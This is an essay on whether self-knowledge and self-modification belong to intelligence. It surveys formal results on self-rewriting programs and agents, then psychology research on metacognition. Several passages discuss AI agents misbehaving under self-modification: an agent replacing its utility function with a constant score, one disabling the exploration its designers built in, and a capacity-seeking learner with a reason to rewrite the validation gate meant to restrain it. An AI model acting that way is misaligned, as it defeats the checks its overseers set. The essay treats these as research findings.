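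Nobody can compute $K$ in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues instead use the errors of a predictor inside the agent. They compare a predictor that keeps learning with a frozen copy of it, so an agent that stops learning scores zero. In their experiment, agents observed only their own actions. Deep networks with linear layers sustained their interactivity, and larger ones reached higher levels of it, while the interactivity of nonlinear networks collapsed.

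These agents learned about their own behavior but could not directly observe the parameters of the predictor that determined their score. This test requires only ordinary learning, which Koch places in the local regime, so it doesn't show whether an agent can deliberately revise how it learns. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of agents that model one another, sets aside the possibility of an agent or its environment modifying the agent's policy.

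### What the choice of environments settles

Environments that respond to an agent's policy occur in ordinary life. Bell and colleagues cite reports of human drivers bullying timid autonomous cars. If a company tried out careful driving on randomly chosen days, other drivers wouldn't know which days those were, and the trial might show a large gain in safety for a small loss of time. Once drivers knew the cars were careful every day, they could cut them off more often, and journeys would take much longer. Alexander and colleagues make the related point that an animal's close relatives have minds much like its own, so knowing what it would do in their place helps it predict them.

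So there is good reason to include such environments in a measure of how well agents achieve their goals. It is less clear whether success in them counts as self-knowledge or as ordinary knowledge. Alexander and colleagues compare an extended environment to a game whose rules depend on the contents of a box, which players may open without penalty. On this comparison, an agent's own policy is just another useful thing to observe, as the third view holds. But looking into a box doesn't change its contents, whereas an agent that discovers it would push the tempting button may become one that wouldn't. To benefit from the discovery, the agent has to be able to change its policy as well as observe it.

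Researchers' choice of environments can determine whether a difference between two agents affects what they achieve. They first have to decide what counts as the agent, because two policies, two programs and two programs with their engineers can differ in different ways. They also have to decide how much weight to give situations in which an agent's success depends on facts about itself. If they give these situations a lot of weight, an agent will usually need self-knowledge to score high. If they leave them out, self-knowledge will matter only when it improves what the agent does. Researchers cannot justify either decision from the formula, so a score alone cannot show that self-knowledge is part of intelligence.

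## Whether the power to change itself makes an agent better at reaching its goals

Formal measures of intelligence mostly count an agent's access to its own processes only by how much it improves the agent's results, so it matters how much an agent can gain by changing itself. The simplest case is a computer program that can rewrite its own instructions.

### What a self-rewriting program can compute

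In 1973 the computer scientists Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow compared two kinds of idealized computer. A fixed-program machine has built-in instructions and can change only its data. A stored-program machine, like nearly all modern computers, keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so a running program can overwrite its own instructions.

The fixed-program machine can still do everything the stored-program machine can, because its built-in program can be an interpreter. The interpreter treats the whole memory of the other machine, including its instructions, as data. It reads the number that stands for the next instruction, carries out the operation that number represents, and moves on. If the simulated program overwrites its instruction 40, the interpreter changes the number in that memory cell and reads the new number when it next gets there. This changes the simulated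 program without changing the interpreter's own instructions.

The simulation is slower, but only by a constant factor. Suppose the interpreter needs at most eight steps for each step it simulates. A calculation that takes the self-rewriting program a million steps will then take the fixed one at most eight million, however often the first program rewrites itself. The slowdown is still limited to a constant factor even if operations on longer numbers take longer, because the interpreter handles much the same numbers as the program it simulates.

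Rewriting itself therefore doesn't let a program solve problems that no fixed program can solve. Discovering a better algorithm doesn't give it a lasting advantage over the interpreter either, because the interpreter would run that algorithm too. But the comparison shows only that some fixed program can match a self-rewriting one. The plain route-finder isn't an interpreter, and its instructions only let it search to a depth of 6.

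### Knowing one's own program text

To rewrite itself deliberately, a program needs to know what it is rewriting. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a result, the recursion theorem, which implies that a program can always obtain its own text, even if it has no equipment for inspecting itself. For any computable procedure $f$ that takes a program text and an input, there is a program $p$ such that, for every input $x$,

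$$p(x) = f(p, x).$$

In other words, a programmer can write any program as if its own text were available to it.

One way to build such a program is to divide it into two parts, A and B. Part B contains the working instructions, and part A only stores a copy of B's text in memory. When B runs, it reads this copy and computes A's text from it, since A is just the instruction to store that copy. B then joins the two texts to get the whole program's text, which it can print, measure or analyze.

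The text does not include the program's current state. The adjustable route-finder could use this method to learn that its search depth starts at 6, but not that the depth is now 5 or that the last search took forty seconds. It could try to reconstruct its state by simulating its own run from the beginning, but the simulation would soon reach the point where the program started to simulate itself. It would then have to simulate that simulation too, and so on, so it would never reach the program's current state. The simulation also couldn't show how fast the machine had been running.

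The text can also become outdated. If an engineer edits part B while the program is running, the copy in part A still describes the old version. This kind of self-description therefore lacks the causal connection that Maes required of a reflective system and that 3-Lisp has. The recursion theorem gives a program limited read access to itself and no write access.

### The emulation penalty

Constant factors in running time matter a great deal to an agent that has to act in time. In an online discussion of self-improving AI, one participant proposed using them to measure how far an agent can modify itself, so as to distinguish self-modification from emulation, in which an agent imitates another program step by step. A person with enough paper can work through any program by hand, but the person doesn't become that program, because it doesn't run directly on the person's brain. Under this proposal,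 an agent has modified itself into another agent only if the new agent has all the hardware resources of the old one.

The proposed measure is the "emulation penalty". For a given program, it is the time the agent's fastest emulation would take, divided by the time the program would take if it ran directly on the agent's hardware. The agent's overall score is its penalty on the worst program:

$$\text{maximum penalty} = \max_{p}\ \frac{\text{time for the agent to emulate } p}{\text{time for } p \text{ to run directly}}$$

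An AI that can write and run machine instructions would have a maximum penalty of 1. The participant guessed that the maximum penalty would be between 10 and 100 for an AI limited to a higher-level programming language, and in the billions or higher for one that had to use an external paper tape.

The measure distinguishes write access from the ability to imitate, but it covers only what an agent is permitted to change. An AI that wrote machine instructions at random would have a perfect score of 1. The measure also leaves out read access. Both route-finders get the same infinite penalty because neither can emulate a chess program, even though only one can adjust its search.

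The score also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Another contribution to the discussion described two AIs that can't modify themselves but can modify each other. If each improves the other for its own purposes, both get better, much as if they were improving themselves. An emulation penalty calculated for either AI alone would not reflect this.

### A higher ceiling

An agent's fixed structure limits how well it can ever perform. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that making part of this structure modifiable can only raise the limit, because the agent can always set the newly flexible parts to the values they had before. If $\Theta$ is the set of settings available to the original agent, $\Theta'$ is a larger set that includes all of them, and $J$ is performance, then

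$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta'} J(\theta) \;\geq\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta} J(\theta).$$

Schaul concludes that an agent able to observe and modify every aspect of itself would in principle have the greatest potential, although something always stays fixed, at least the laws of physics.

The argument concerns the best an agent could do, which may differ from what it will do. Suppose the plain route-finder, with its depth fixed at 6, gets passengers home in 30 minutes on average. The adjustable program might average 27 minutes with the best rule for changing its depth, but 40 with a bad one.

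Schaul allows for this, noting that the dynamics of learning could prevent an agent from recovering its old performance. Schaul also names two conditions for self-improvement, apart from having enough computing power. The agent needs feedback that reliably indicates what counts as better, since without feedback it is only modifying itself. It also needs broad enough experience, because even an agent with perfect feedback may never try the behavior that the feedback would reward. Extra flexibility can make the second condition harder to meet, since an agent with ten adjustable parts and ten possible values for each has ten billion combinations to consider.

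An adjustable program with its search depth set to 6 is also slightly slower than one built with that depth, because the code that reads and resets the depth takes some time and memory. The machine comparison shows that an agent doesn't need to rewrite its basic machinery to be capable of a great deal. A fixed interpreter with enough memory can already run any program, though more slowly by a constant factor. Schaul's argument matters most for agents like the plain route-finder, whose fixed structure rules out most of what they might usefully do.

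### Ideal agents gain nothing

An agent that always made the best possible decisions would avoid harmful changes to itself, but Everitt and colleagues prove that it would gain nothing from the power to change itself. Their result depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

In their model, every action includes a choice of the policy that will act next. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function, which gives each history a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these scores over its whole future, multiplying each score by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The agent can make any available modification at any time, and the model assumes that neither the world nor the utility function responds to the modifications themselves.

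Everitt and colleagues compare three ways for the agent to calculate the value $Q$ of an action. In simplified notation, they are:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,\right]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,\right]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\,\right]
\end{aligned}$$

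Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, $u_t$ is the agent's current utility function, and $u_{t+1}$ is its utility function after the action. $V$ is the value of the rest of the future, calculated the same way as the $Q$ on the same line. The superscript on $V$ shows whether the agent expects to keep following its current policy, $\pi$, or to follow the policy that the action installs, $\pi_{t+1}$.

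A hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. The chess-playing agent that replaced its utility function with a constant score of 1 reasoned this way. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a score of 1 at every step is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, the highest possible total. A hedonistic agent can therefore always make this replacement and be acting optimally, even if it never wins another game.

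An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but assumes it will keep following its current policy even if it installs a different one. In chess, it is indifferent between installing an excellent policy and one that loses every game, as long as it makes the same move now. It doesn't seek to change itself, but it may seriously damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it correctly predicts that the new policy will make the later decisions. If it considered replacing its utility function with a constant, it would realize that its future self would play worse chess, and would reject the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions as good as the original policy's, though only in the situations the agent actually reaches. Bill Hibbard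 had already shown that realistic agents have at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself, but so do ignorant agents, and they might just as easily pick a disastrous policy.

So the option to self-modify is harmless for a realistic agent, but it is also useless, because any self-modifying policy has an equivalent that never modifies itself. The equivalent is a list of the actions that the self-modifying agent would take on the world after each possible history, given all its changes of policy. This list is itself a policy, and it earns the same utility. For example, an agent that plans to install a winter driving policy when it first sees snow could instead start with a single policy of driving one way until the first snowfall and another way afterwards.

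This is like the interpreter's simulation of a self-rewriting program, but without the slowdown, because the model doesn't include the agent's computing time. Everitt and colleagues mention that some modifications could help by reducing computing time while leaving behavior essentially the same. In their model, though, a faster agent that behaves identically gets the same utility.

Realistic agents can also make changes that their designers would regret. Designers often make agents occasionally try actions that seem worse, so that they don't get stuck with mistaken beliefs about the world. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may turn off this exploration, because it usually lowers the agent's expected utility. The agent would then be less likely to discover any mistakes in its beliefs. The proof is still correct, because it measures performance by the agent's own beliefs.

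### When a rewrite pays for itself

A bounded agent has a reason to change itself that an ideal agent lacks, which is to save time or memory. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds per task. It can spend 200 seconds rewriting itself, after which each task will take 6 seconds. With $n$ tasks to do, the rewrite saves time if

$$200 + 6n < 10n, \quad\text{or}\quad n > 50.$$

| Tasks | Time without the rewrite | Time with the rewrite |
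|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 seconds | 380 seconds |
| 50 | 500 seconds | 500 seconds |
| 100 | 1,000 seconds | 800 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10,000 seconds | 6,200 seconds |

The same rewrite wastes time on one workload and saves a lot of it on another. Deadlines can matter even more than total time. If every answer is worthless after 8 seconds, and the original program always takes longer than that, the rewrite is worth making even for a single task, provided the program can finish rewriting itself before the task arrives.

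A constant slowdown can also remove the whole benefit. If the program can't replace its own code and has to run the new method in an interpreter that doubles its running time from 6 seconds to 12, each task will take longer than the original 10 seconds and the change will never save time. It can save time only if the interpreter slows the new method by a factor of less than about 1.67, the ratio of 10 to 6. So a constant factor, which Cook and Reckhow could ignore when they asked what machines can compute, may determine whether a particular agent should change itself.

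The program may not know how many tasks are coming. A cautious rule is to do the first 50 tasks in the old way and rewrite only if another one arrives. If there are 50 tasks or fewer, the program loses nothing. If there are more, it takes $500 + 200 + 6(n - 50) = 400 + 6n$ seconds, which is 200 seconds longer than if it had rewritten itself at the start. So the rule never takes more than 200 seconds longer than the best choice in hindsight. To follow it, the program has to know how long its tasks take, which it can measure, and how long they would take after the rewrite, which it can predict only if it understands its own code well.

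If an engineer prepared the faster version on another computer and installed it between tasks, the program would save 4 seconds on every task without spending 200 seconds first.

### Small errors and distant losses

The example assumes that the program's estimates are correct. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, investigate what happens when a self-modifying agent makes slightly imperfect decisions. They use the model from Everitt and colleagues, but require only that the total discounted utility the agent can expect at the start is within a small amount $\epsilon$ of the best possible. They prove that by step $t$, the agent's expected loss over the rest of its future can be as large as about

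$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The reason is that the agent discounts future utility, so a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. An agent that is within $\epsilon$ of the best at the start can therefore lose up to $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at step $t$. This limit grows exponentially with $t$ until it reaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most utility the agent could earn.

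For example, let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and $\epsilon$ be 0.01. The agent can then earn at most 10, so the loss permitted at the start is a thousandth of the maximum. The permitted loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps, and by step 67 it exceeds all the reward the agent can still earn. Tětek and colleagues describe an agent that comes close to this limit. It has two possible actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and at each step it installs the next in a long series of policies. With these numbers, the first 66 policies take the good action, and all the later ones take the bad action forever. Discounted to the start, the lost reward adds up to slightly less than 0.01.

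The limit also applies only on average. Tětek and colleagues point out that an agent can accept a change that would ruin it after a particular observation if it considers that observation unlikely enough. With the same numbers, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all its later utility would reduce its expected utility by about 0.009, which is within the limit.

Self-modification doesn't increase the losses from other imperfections in this way. Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too strong a preference for the near future. These agents go on taking the best actions according to their nearly correct knowledge, and they judge any change that would make them choose worse to be a bad one. A wrong belief may still cause a larger loss at first. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the probabilities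 can cause a loss of up to about 1.65, but this limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1.

The result for imperfect decisions is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that most agents will deteriorate so badly. It also depends less on self-modification than it first appears. A single fixed policy could act well for 66 steps and badly afterwards, and it would have the same value at the start as a self-modifying agent that did the same. The contrast with agents that can't modify themselves therefore requires assuming that their decisions stay equally good in every situation they meet. This is plausible if they use the same reliable decision procedure throughout. An agent that can modify itself can replace the procedure, so the fact that it works well today is weaker evidence of how the agent will decide later.

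Whether the agent has become worse at reaching its goals depends on whether the discounting is part of the goal. If the agent really cares only a tenth as much about what happens 22 steps from now as about the present, it has lost almost nothing by its own standard. But designers often use discounting only because planning for the distant future is too hard to compute, and they would then have good reason to regard the later collapse as a failure.

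An agent that knew its decisions were unreliable might hesitate to install a new policy. Tětek and colleagues doubt that this knowledge would help in their model, because the agent's reasoning about its own unreliability would also be unreliable. They suggest studying agents that can reason more accurately about their own limits than about the rest of the world. For such agents, being able to inspect their own processes could make changing them less risky.

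### Losing the ability to learn

Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn from evidence. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider a learner that predicts labels from examples and can change how it learns. They sort the changes it can make into five types, which they call axes.

| Axis | What the agent changes | How this can affect learning |
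|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Its learning procedure, such as the size of its updates | Changes how it searches its set of prediction rules, but not the set |
| Representational | The set of prediction rules it can express | Enlarges or shrinks the set directly |
| Architectural | How information flows between its parts, for example by adding a planner | Matters through the rules that the new design can express |
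| Substrate | The machine it runs on, including its memory | Matters if it changes what the agent can compute or store, or which rules it can express |
| Metacognitive | How it selects and approves changes | Determines which of the other changes happen |

Wang and colleagues call a set of rules learnable if some number of examples is enough to find a rule nearly as good as the best in the set. This has to work with high probability for any source of examples, as long as each example is drawn from it independently. Learnability depends on the set's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. If a set contains rules to match any labels at all, finding one that matches the labels seen so far is no evidence that it will match new ones.

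Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that classifies numbers by whether a polynomial is positive or negative. Suppose it uses the time of day to predict whether a road will be jammed. A polynomial of degree 2 can switch from clear to jammed and back, which is enough for one rush hour. Each further degree allows one more switch, and a polynomial of degree 9 can match any pattern in ten observations, even if the labels are random. If the learner raises the degree whenever this improves its fit, every step may look like progress, but its perfect fit to the ten observations is no evidence that it will predict tomorrow's traffic correctly.

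The main theorem is that a self-modifying learner keeps its guarantee of learnability if and only if all the rules it could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension at each stage isn't enough. For example, an agent might use one fixed rule at a time but be able to rewrite itself to use any possible rule. Its VC dimension would be 0 at every stage, since one rule can label a case in only one way. But the agent would still be choosing among all possible rules, and no amount of evidence could guarantee a good choice.

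A fixed learner starting with the same unlimited set of rules would have the same problem. Self-modification is dangerous here because it can take an agent from a limited set to an unlimited one, a little at a time. To prove that this can happen, Wang and colleagues assume that the agent can always find a change that increases its capacity without worsening its fit, and that it values capacity for its own sake. An agent that valued only fit would have no reason to increase its capacity once it matched all its data. But it could still reach an unlimited set as more data arrived, unless something limited its capacity.

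Wang and colleagues propose a two-gate rule to prevent this. The validation gate requires a change to improve the agent's predictions on data it hasn't trained on, by a margin that allows for sampling error. The capacity gate requires the new rules to belong to a family whose VC dimension is within a limit set before anyone looks at the validation data. The limit can be higher when there is more training data.

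Suppose every measured error rate in the family is within 2 percentage points of the true one, and each change must lower the true error by at least 1 point. The validation gate then requires a measured improvement of 5 points, for example from 20% to 15%. In that example, the true error was at least 18% before the change and is at most 17% after it. The 1-point minimum also limits the number of changes. If the true error starts at 20% and the best rule in the family has a true error of 5%, the agent can make at most 15 changes.

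The rule works only if the agent can't weaken it. An agent that seeks more capacity has a reason to rewrite the gate, and a second gate to protect the first would need protection too. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this, but they suggest that people could make the gate unchangeable, enforce it from outside, or require every change to it to preserve the same limit on capacity.

Too little capacity can be just as harmful. The set of rules of the form "answer yes if the number is at least $k$", where $k$ can be any whole number, has a VC dimension of only 1, so an ordinary computer can learn these rules easily. Wang and colleagues show that an agent can lose this ability if it moves to a machine with a fixed number of memory states. With 100 states, it can distinguish at most 100 values of $k$, however much data it sees.

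These are worst-case results, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often predict far better than such theory would suggest. So an agent that grows beyond the point where its guarantee applies may continue to learn well, but without theoretical assurance that it will.

### Whether a harmful ability can be part of intelligence

Even if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, it can include abilities that sometimes make an agent worse at achieving them. Learning is one example. On their first day in a country where traffic comes from the left, a driver who has learned to look right before crossing a junction will be in more danger than a beginner. Wang and colleagues' theorem applies to ordinary learning as much as to self-modification, and nobody would exclude learning from intelligence because a learner can overfit its data.

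The objection is stronger against the permission to change oneself than against the skill of doing it well. Suppose two programs can make the 200-second rewrite described above, and both return to their original code after each batch of tasks. The first makes the rewrite before every batch, and the second only before batches of more than 50 tasks. On a batch of 30, the first takes 380 seconds, while the second takes 300, the same as a program with no write access. On a batch of 100, both take 800 seconds instead of 1,000. Although the two programs have the same permissions, only the second is never slower than a program with no write access.

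Goertzel's definition of self-programming avoids the problem by excluding changes that lower intelligence. This seems too generous for a measure of ability, which would have to count harmful changes too. Otherwise, a program that made one helpful change and nine harmful ones could get credit for the helpful one alone.

The value of write access also depends on how capable the agent already is. Suppose a failed rewrite increases the time per task from 10 seconds to 14, and the agent can't undo it. If rewrites succeed with probability $p$, the expected saving per task is $4p - 4(1-p) = 4(2p - 1)$ seconds. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time saves an average of 3.2 seconds per task, so the rewrite is worth trying if there are more than about 62 tasks. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time loses an average of 0.8 seconds per task and should never try. Write access therefore can't add a fixed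 amount to an agent's intelligence. It is worth more to agents that already understand their own code, and an agent that doesn't may be better off without it.

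## Whether intelligence and self-monitoring come apart in people

If self-monitoring is part of intelligence, people who reason well should usually know how well they are reasoning. If it is a separate dimension, some people should reason well but judge their own thinking badly, or the reverse. Psychologists have looked for these patterns for decades, but their results depend heavily on how they measure metacognition.

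### Confidence ratings, thinking aloud and questionnaires

In laboratory studies, people usually answer a series of questions and rate their confidence after each one. Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 questions, get 70 right and feel confident about 60 of their answers. Anna is confident about 55 of her right answers and 5 of her wrong ones. Ben is confident about 42 of his right answers and 18 of his wrong ones, which is 60% of each group, so he is no more likely to be right when he feels confident than when he doesn't.

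Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, use the term "metacognitive sensitivity" for what Anna has and Ben lacks. They distinguish it from bias, the overall tendency to feel confident, which is the same for both. Sensitivity also depends on how hard the task is. Somebody who guesses every answer can't tell which guesses are right, however good they are at monitoring their own thinking.

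Fleming and Lau therefore compare two numbers. The first, $d'$, measures how well a person can tell two kinds of thing apart, leaving aside any habit of favoring one answer. The second, meta-$d'$, is the $d'$ that would have produced the person's confidence ratings if they had judged their own answers perfectly. Metacognitive efficiency is meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$. If $d'$ is 2 and meta-$d'$ is 1.4, the efficiency is 0.7, which means the person has lost 30% of the evidence behind their choices by the time they rate their confidence.

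Educational psychologists often ask people to think aloud while solving a problem or studying a text. Raters then score the recordings for signs of planning, checking and changing strategy. This method covers control as well as monitoring, but it takes so much work that samples are usually small. Raters can also hear how well the person is solving the problem, which may influence their scores.

Questionnaires are much easier to administer. They ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I am aware of my strengths and weaknesses", but answering accurately requires the self-knowledge that the questionnaire is supposed to measure. Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, tested whether people can answer accurately. In that study, 179 adults took a short version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test that involves finding the missing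 piece of a pattern, and judged which of two boxes contained more dots. About four weeks later, they rated their own self-monitoring.

People who rated their own self-monitoring higher tended to score lower on Raven's, with a correlation of −.23 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Among the 87 people who rated their confidence on Raven's, those who rated their self-monitoring higher also showed a smaller difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Questionnaire scores were not reliably related to efficiency on the dots task.

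The methods give different results partly because they measure different things. Confidence ratings test whether people can judge single answers, thinking aloud shows how they manage a whole task, and questionnaires record their opinions of themselves. Questionnaire results therefore deserve the least weight here, although they make up much of the evidence.

### Part of intelligence, independent of it, or overlapping

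The psychologist Marcel Veenman compared three models of how metacognition relates to intelligence. In the first, metacognition is a facet of general intelligence. In the second, the two are independent. In the third, the mixed model, they overlap, but metacognition also makes a separate contribution to learning. If metacognition is only a facet of intelligence, then measuring it should not improve a prediction of students' results that already fully accounts for their intelligence.

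*Metacognitive monitoring and metacognitive strategies of gifted and average children* concludes from Veenman's summary of many studies that the mixed model fits best, with low to medium correlations between intelligence and metacognitive skill. In a 2006 review, Veenman and two colleagues estimated that intelligence alone accounted for about 10% of the variation in learning results, and metacognitive skill alone for about 17%. Another 20% could be due to either, because people who had more of one tended to have more of the other.

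Ohtani and Hisasaka's 2018 meta-analysis of 149 samples from 118 articles also supports the mixed model. They found a weak overall correlation between metacognition and intelligence, but its size depended on how metacognition was measured. Double reports that it was only .13 for questionnaires. The method also affected the correlation between metacognition and academic performance, which was .19 for questionnaires and .53 for tasks that tested metacognition directly, according to de Araujo, Gomes and Jelihovschi's *Performance-based metacognitive tests versus self-report* (2025).

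Ohtani and Hisasaka also found that metacognition still predicted academic performance after they controlled for intelligence. If intelligence had a correlation of .5 with school results, for example, it would account for 25% of the variation in them. Adding a questionnaire with the correlations of .13 and .19 would raise the figure to about 26.6%. A direct test of metacognition could add considerably more if it did not overlap too much with intelligence.

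This extra predictive power is weaker evidence for a separate dimension than it seems, because it may only mean that the intelligence test didn't measure all of intelligence. Adding a vocabulary test to Raven's matrices would probably also improve predictions of school results, but few people would conclude that vocabulary lies outside intelligence.

The newer performance tests raise the opposite concern, that they may measure ordinary reasoning. De Araujo and colleagues gave 264 Brazilian students and graduates a test called Meta-Text. For each of its 18 questions, participants chose sentences that would achieve a writer's aim, said whether they thought they had chosen correctly, and looked for mistakes in someone else's text. Their overall scores predicted their results in a national exam (standardized coefficient of .47), whereas a questionnaire about how they regulated their studying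 did not. But choosing sentences and finding mistakes in a text both require verbal reasoning, and the researchers did not control for intelligence.

### Newer estimates

Confidence ratings allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can measure self-monitoring on one task and intelligence on another. Double's participants did both tasks, so researchers can compare their Raven's scores with their efficiency on the dots task.

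Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, combined 43 sets of results from memory experiments with 2,406 participants. Participants studied words or pictures, estimated how likely they were to remember each one, and later tried to recall them. The researchers excluded multiple-choice tests because weak learners guess more often, and a lucky guess on an item they expected to forget looks like a failure of self-monitoring.

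| Measure of metacognition | Measure of ability | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires, many studies | Intelligence tests | .13 | Ohtani and Hisasaka |
| Ratings of one's own self-monitoring | Raven's | −.23 | Double |
| Efficiency of confidence on the dots task | Raven's | −.02 | Double |
| Accuracy in predicting which items one will recall | Share of items recalled | −.10 | Hu and colleagues |

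Hu and colleagues attribute their negative result to underconfidence. The best learners recalled more of the items they had expected to forget. However, the study measured ability by memory for the same items, which is much narrower than intelligence.

The correlation of −.02 is weak evidence for the second view because the measure behind it is unstable. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, examined 17 measures based on confidence, using existing data that included 70 people tested on six days. When Rahnev calculated efficiency from 50 answers at a time, the agreement between days was only .16, and with 400 answers it rose only to .42. Double's dots task had 108 scored answers. A measure that ranks people so differently from day to day can't correlate strongly with anything, so a result near zero doesn't show that the two abilities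 are unrelated.

Some evidence suggests that people have a general ability to judge their own answers. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, compared metacognitive efficiency on four tasks involving memory, vision and executive function. They found positive correlations for five of the six pairs of tasks, including pairs in which skill at the two tasks was unrelated. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* reports a correlation of .37 between metacognitive ability on a memory task and on a learning task, but almost none between that ability and performance on either task.

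These results fit the second view better than the first. The ability to judge one's own answers carries over between tasks when skill does not, which would be strange if that ability were simply a by-product of skill at each task. But researchers design measures of this ability to be independent of task performance, so the lack of correlation between the two is partly a result of the method. A better test would compare a stable measure of self-monitoring with a broad set of intelligence tests.

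Son and Hausman (2024), in *A Special Issue Introduction*, argue for treating metacognition and intelligence as related but distinct. They point out that tournament chess players remain overconfident despite years of feedback, and that people diagnosed with depression are less overconfident than the general population. Since nobody would call the chess players unintelligent, they conclude that inaccurate self-assessment is a poor sign of low intelligence. The depression example is less persuasive because mood and tiredness also affect memory and reasoning.

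### What intelligence tests miss

In *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009), a book about rationality, the psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguished the algorithmic mind from the reflective mind. The algorithmic mind is a person's capacity to hold information, suppress an automatic response and work through alternatives. The reflective mind consists of their goals, beliefs and habits of thought, such as whether they look for evidence against their own opinions, and it determines when they use that capacity. Intelligence tests tell people to concentrate and do their best, whereas in daily life people have to notice for themselves that a problem needs more thought. Stanovich therefore thinks the tests mainly measure the algorithmic mind.

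One of his examples is a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that there is no way to know, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Most can follow the reasoning easily once somebody tells them to consider both cases.

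Stanovich and his colleague Richard West tested whether more intelligent people avoid such failures. In one experiment, they told American students about a German car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. Nearly 80% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistic about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only about half thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher scores on the SAT, a university admissions test that correlates strongly with intelligence, favored their own country's car as much as the others did.

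In further studies, Stanovich and West found little or no relationship between SAT scores and several other well-known biases. But students with higher scores did better on some tasks, such as judging whether an argument was logically valid when its conclusion was unbelievable.

In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a long test of rational thinking, and scores on it correlated at about .7 with cognitive ability. The psychologist Stuart Ritchie objected in a review that a test so closely related to intelligence needs to predict something that intelligence tests do not. Stanovich can answer that a correlation of .7 leaves about half the variation unexplained, but the same is true of many pairs of tests that psychologists count as measures of intelligence.

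Ritchie's objection is strong against the claim that rationality as a whole is separate from intelligence. It is weaker against the result about the two cars, where able students showed as much bias as anyone else. But this result concerns whether people question their first reaction, which is only one part of self-monitoring. It doesn't show that they couldn't examine their reasoning if they tried.

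### The reasons people give

People may also be unable to observe their own thinking accurately when they try. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

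In another study, people memorized pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorizing related pairs roughly doubled the chance of giving the intended answer, in this case Tide. But people usually gave other reasons for their answers, such as Tide being the best-known detergent.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and instead explain their behavior with general theories about why people do things. In a supporting study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants read about a job applicant, rated her, and then said which facts about her had influenced each rating. Their answers closely matched the guesses of people who had not read about her and only imagined how each fact might affect such a rating. For most of the ratings, neither group identified the real influences.

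This last result fits the third view because it implies that people explain themselves much as they explain others. It does little to weaken Shoemaker's argument about self-blindness, since people can know what they believe without knowing what caused the belief.

The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. People chose one of the two rightmost pairs 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if position had no effect among the four pairs, so position need only have changed about a fifth of the choices. Most of the people who denied that it had influenced them could have been correct. In 1980, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon raised a broader objection. They argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they work, and that Nisbett and Wilson had asked afterwards about causes people may never have attended to. This would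 help explain why thinking aloud is more informative than questionnaires.

Choice-blindness experiments avoid the problem with the stockings, because the researchers know that an individual's explanation can't be right. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about 13% of the switches at the time. Counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed something wrong raised the figure to only about a quarter. Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

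Most people don't care much about choosing between photographs of strangers, and some may have forgotten which face they chose. But anyone who remembered preferring a face for its dark hair should have been surprised to receive a picture of a blonde. The explanations people gave therefore can't have come from a reliable record of how they had decided.

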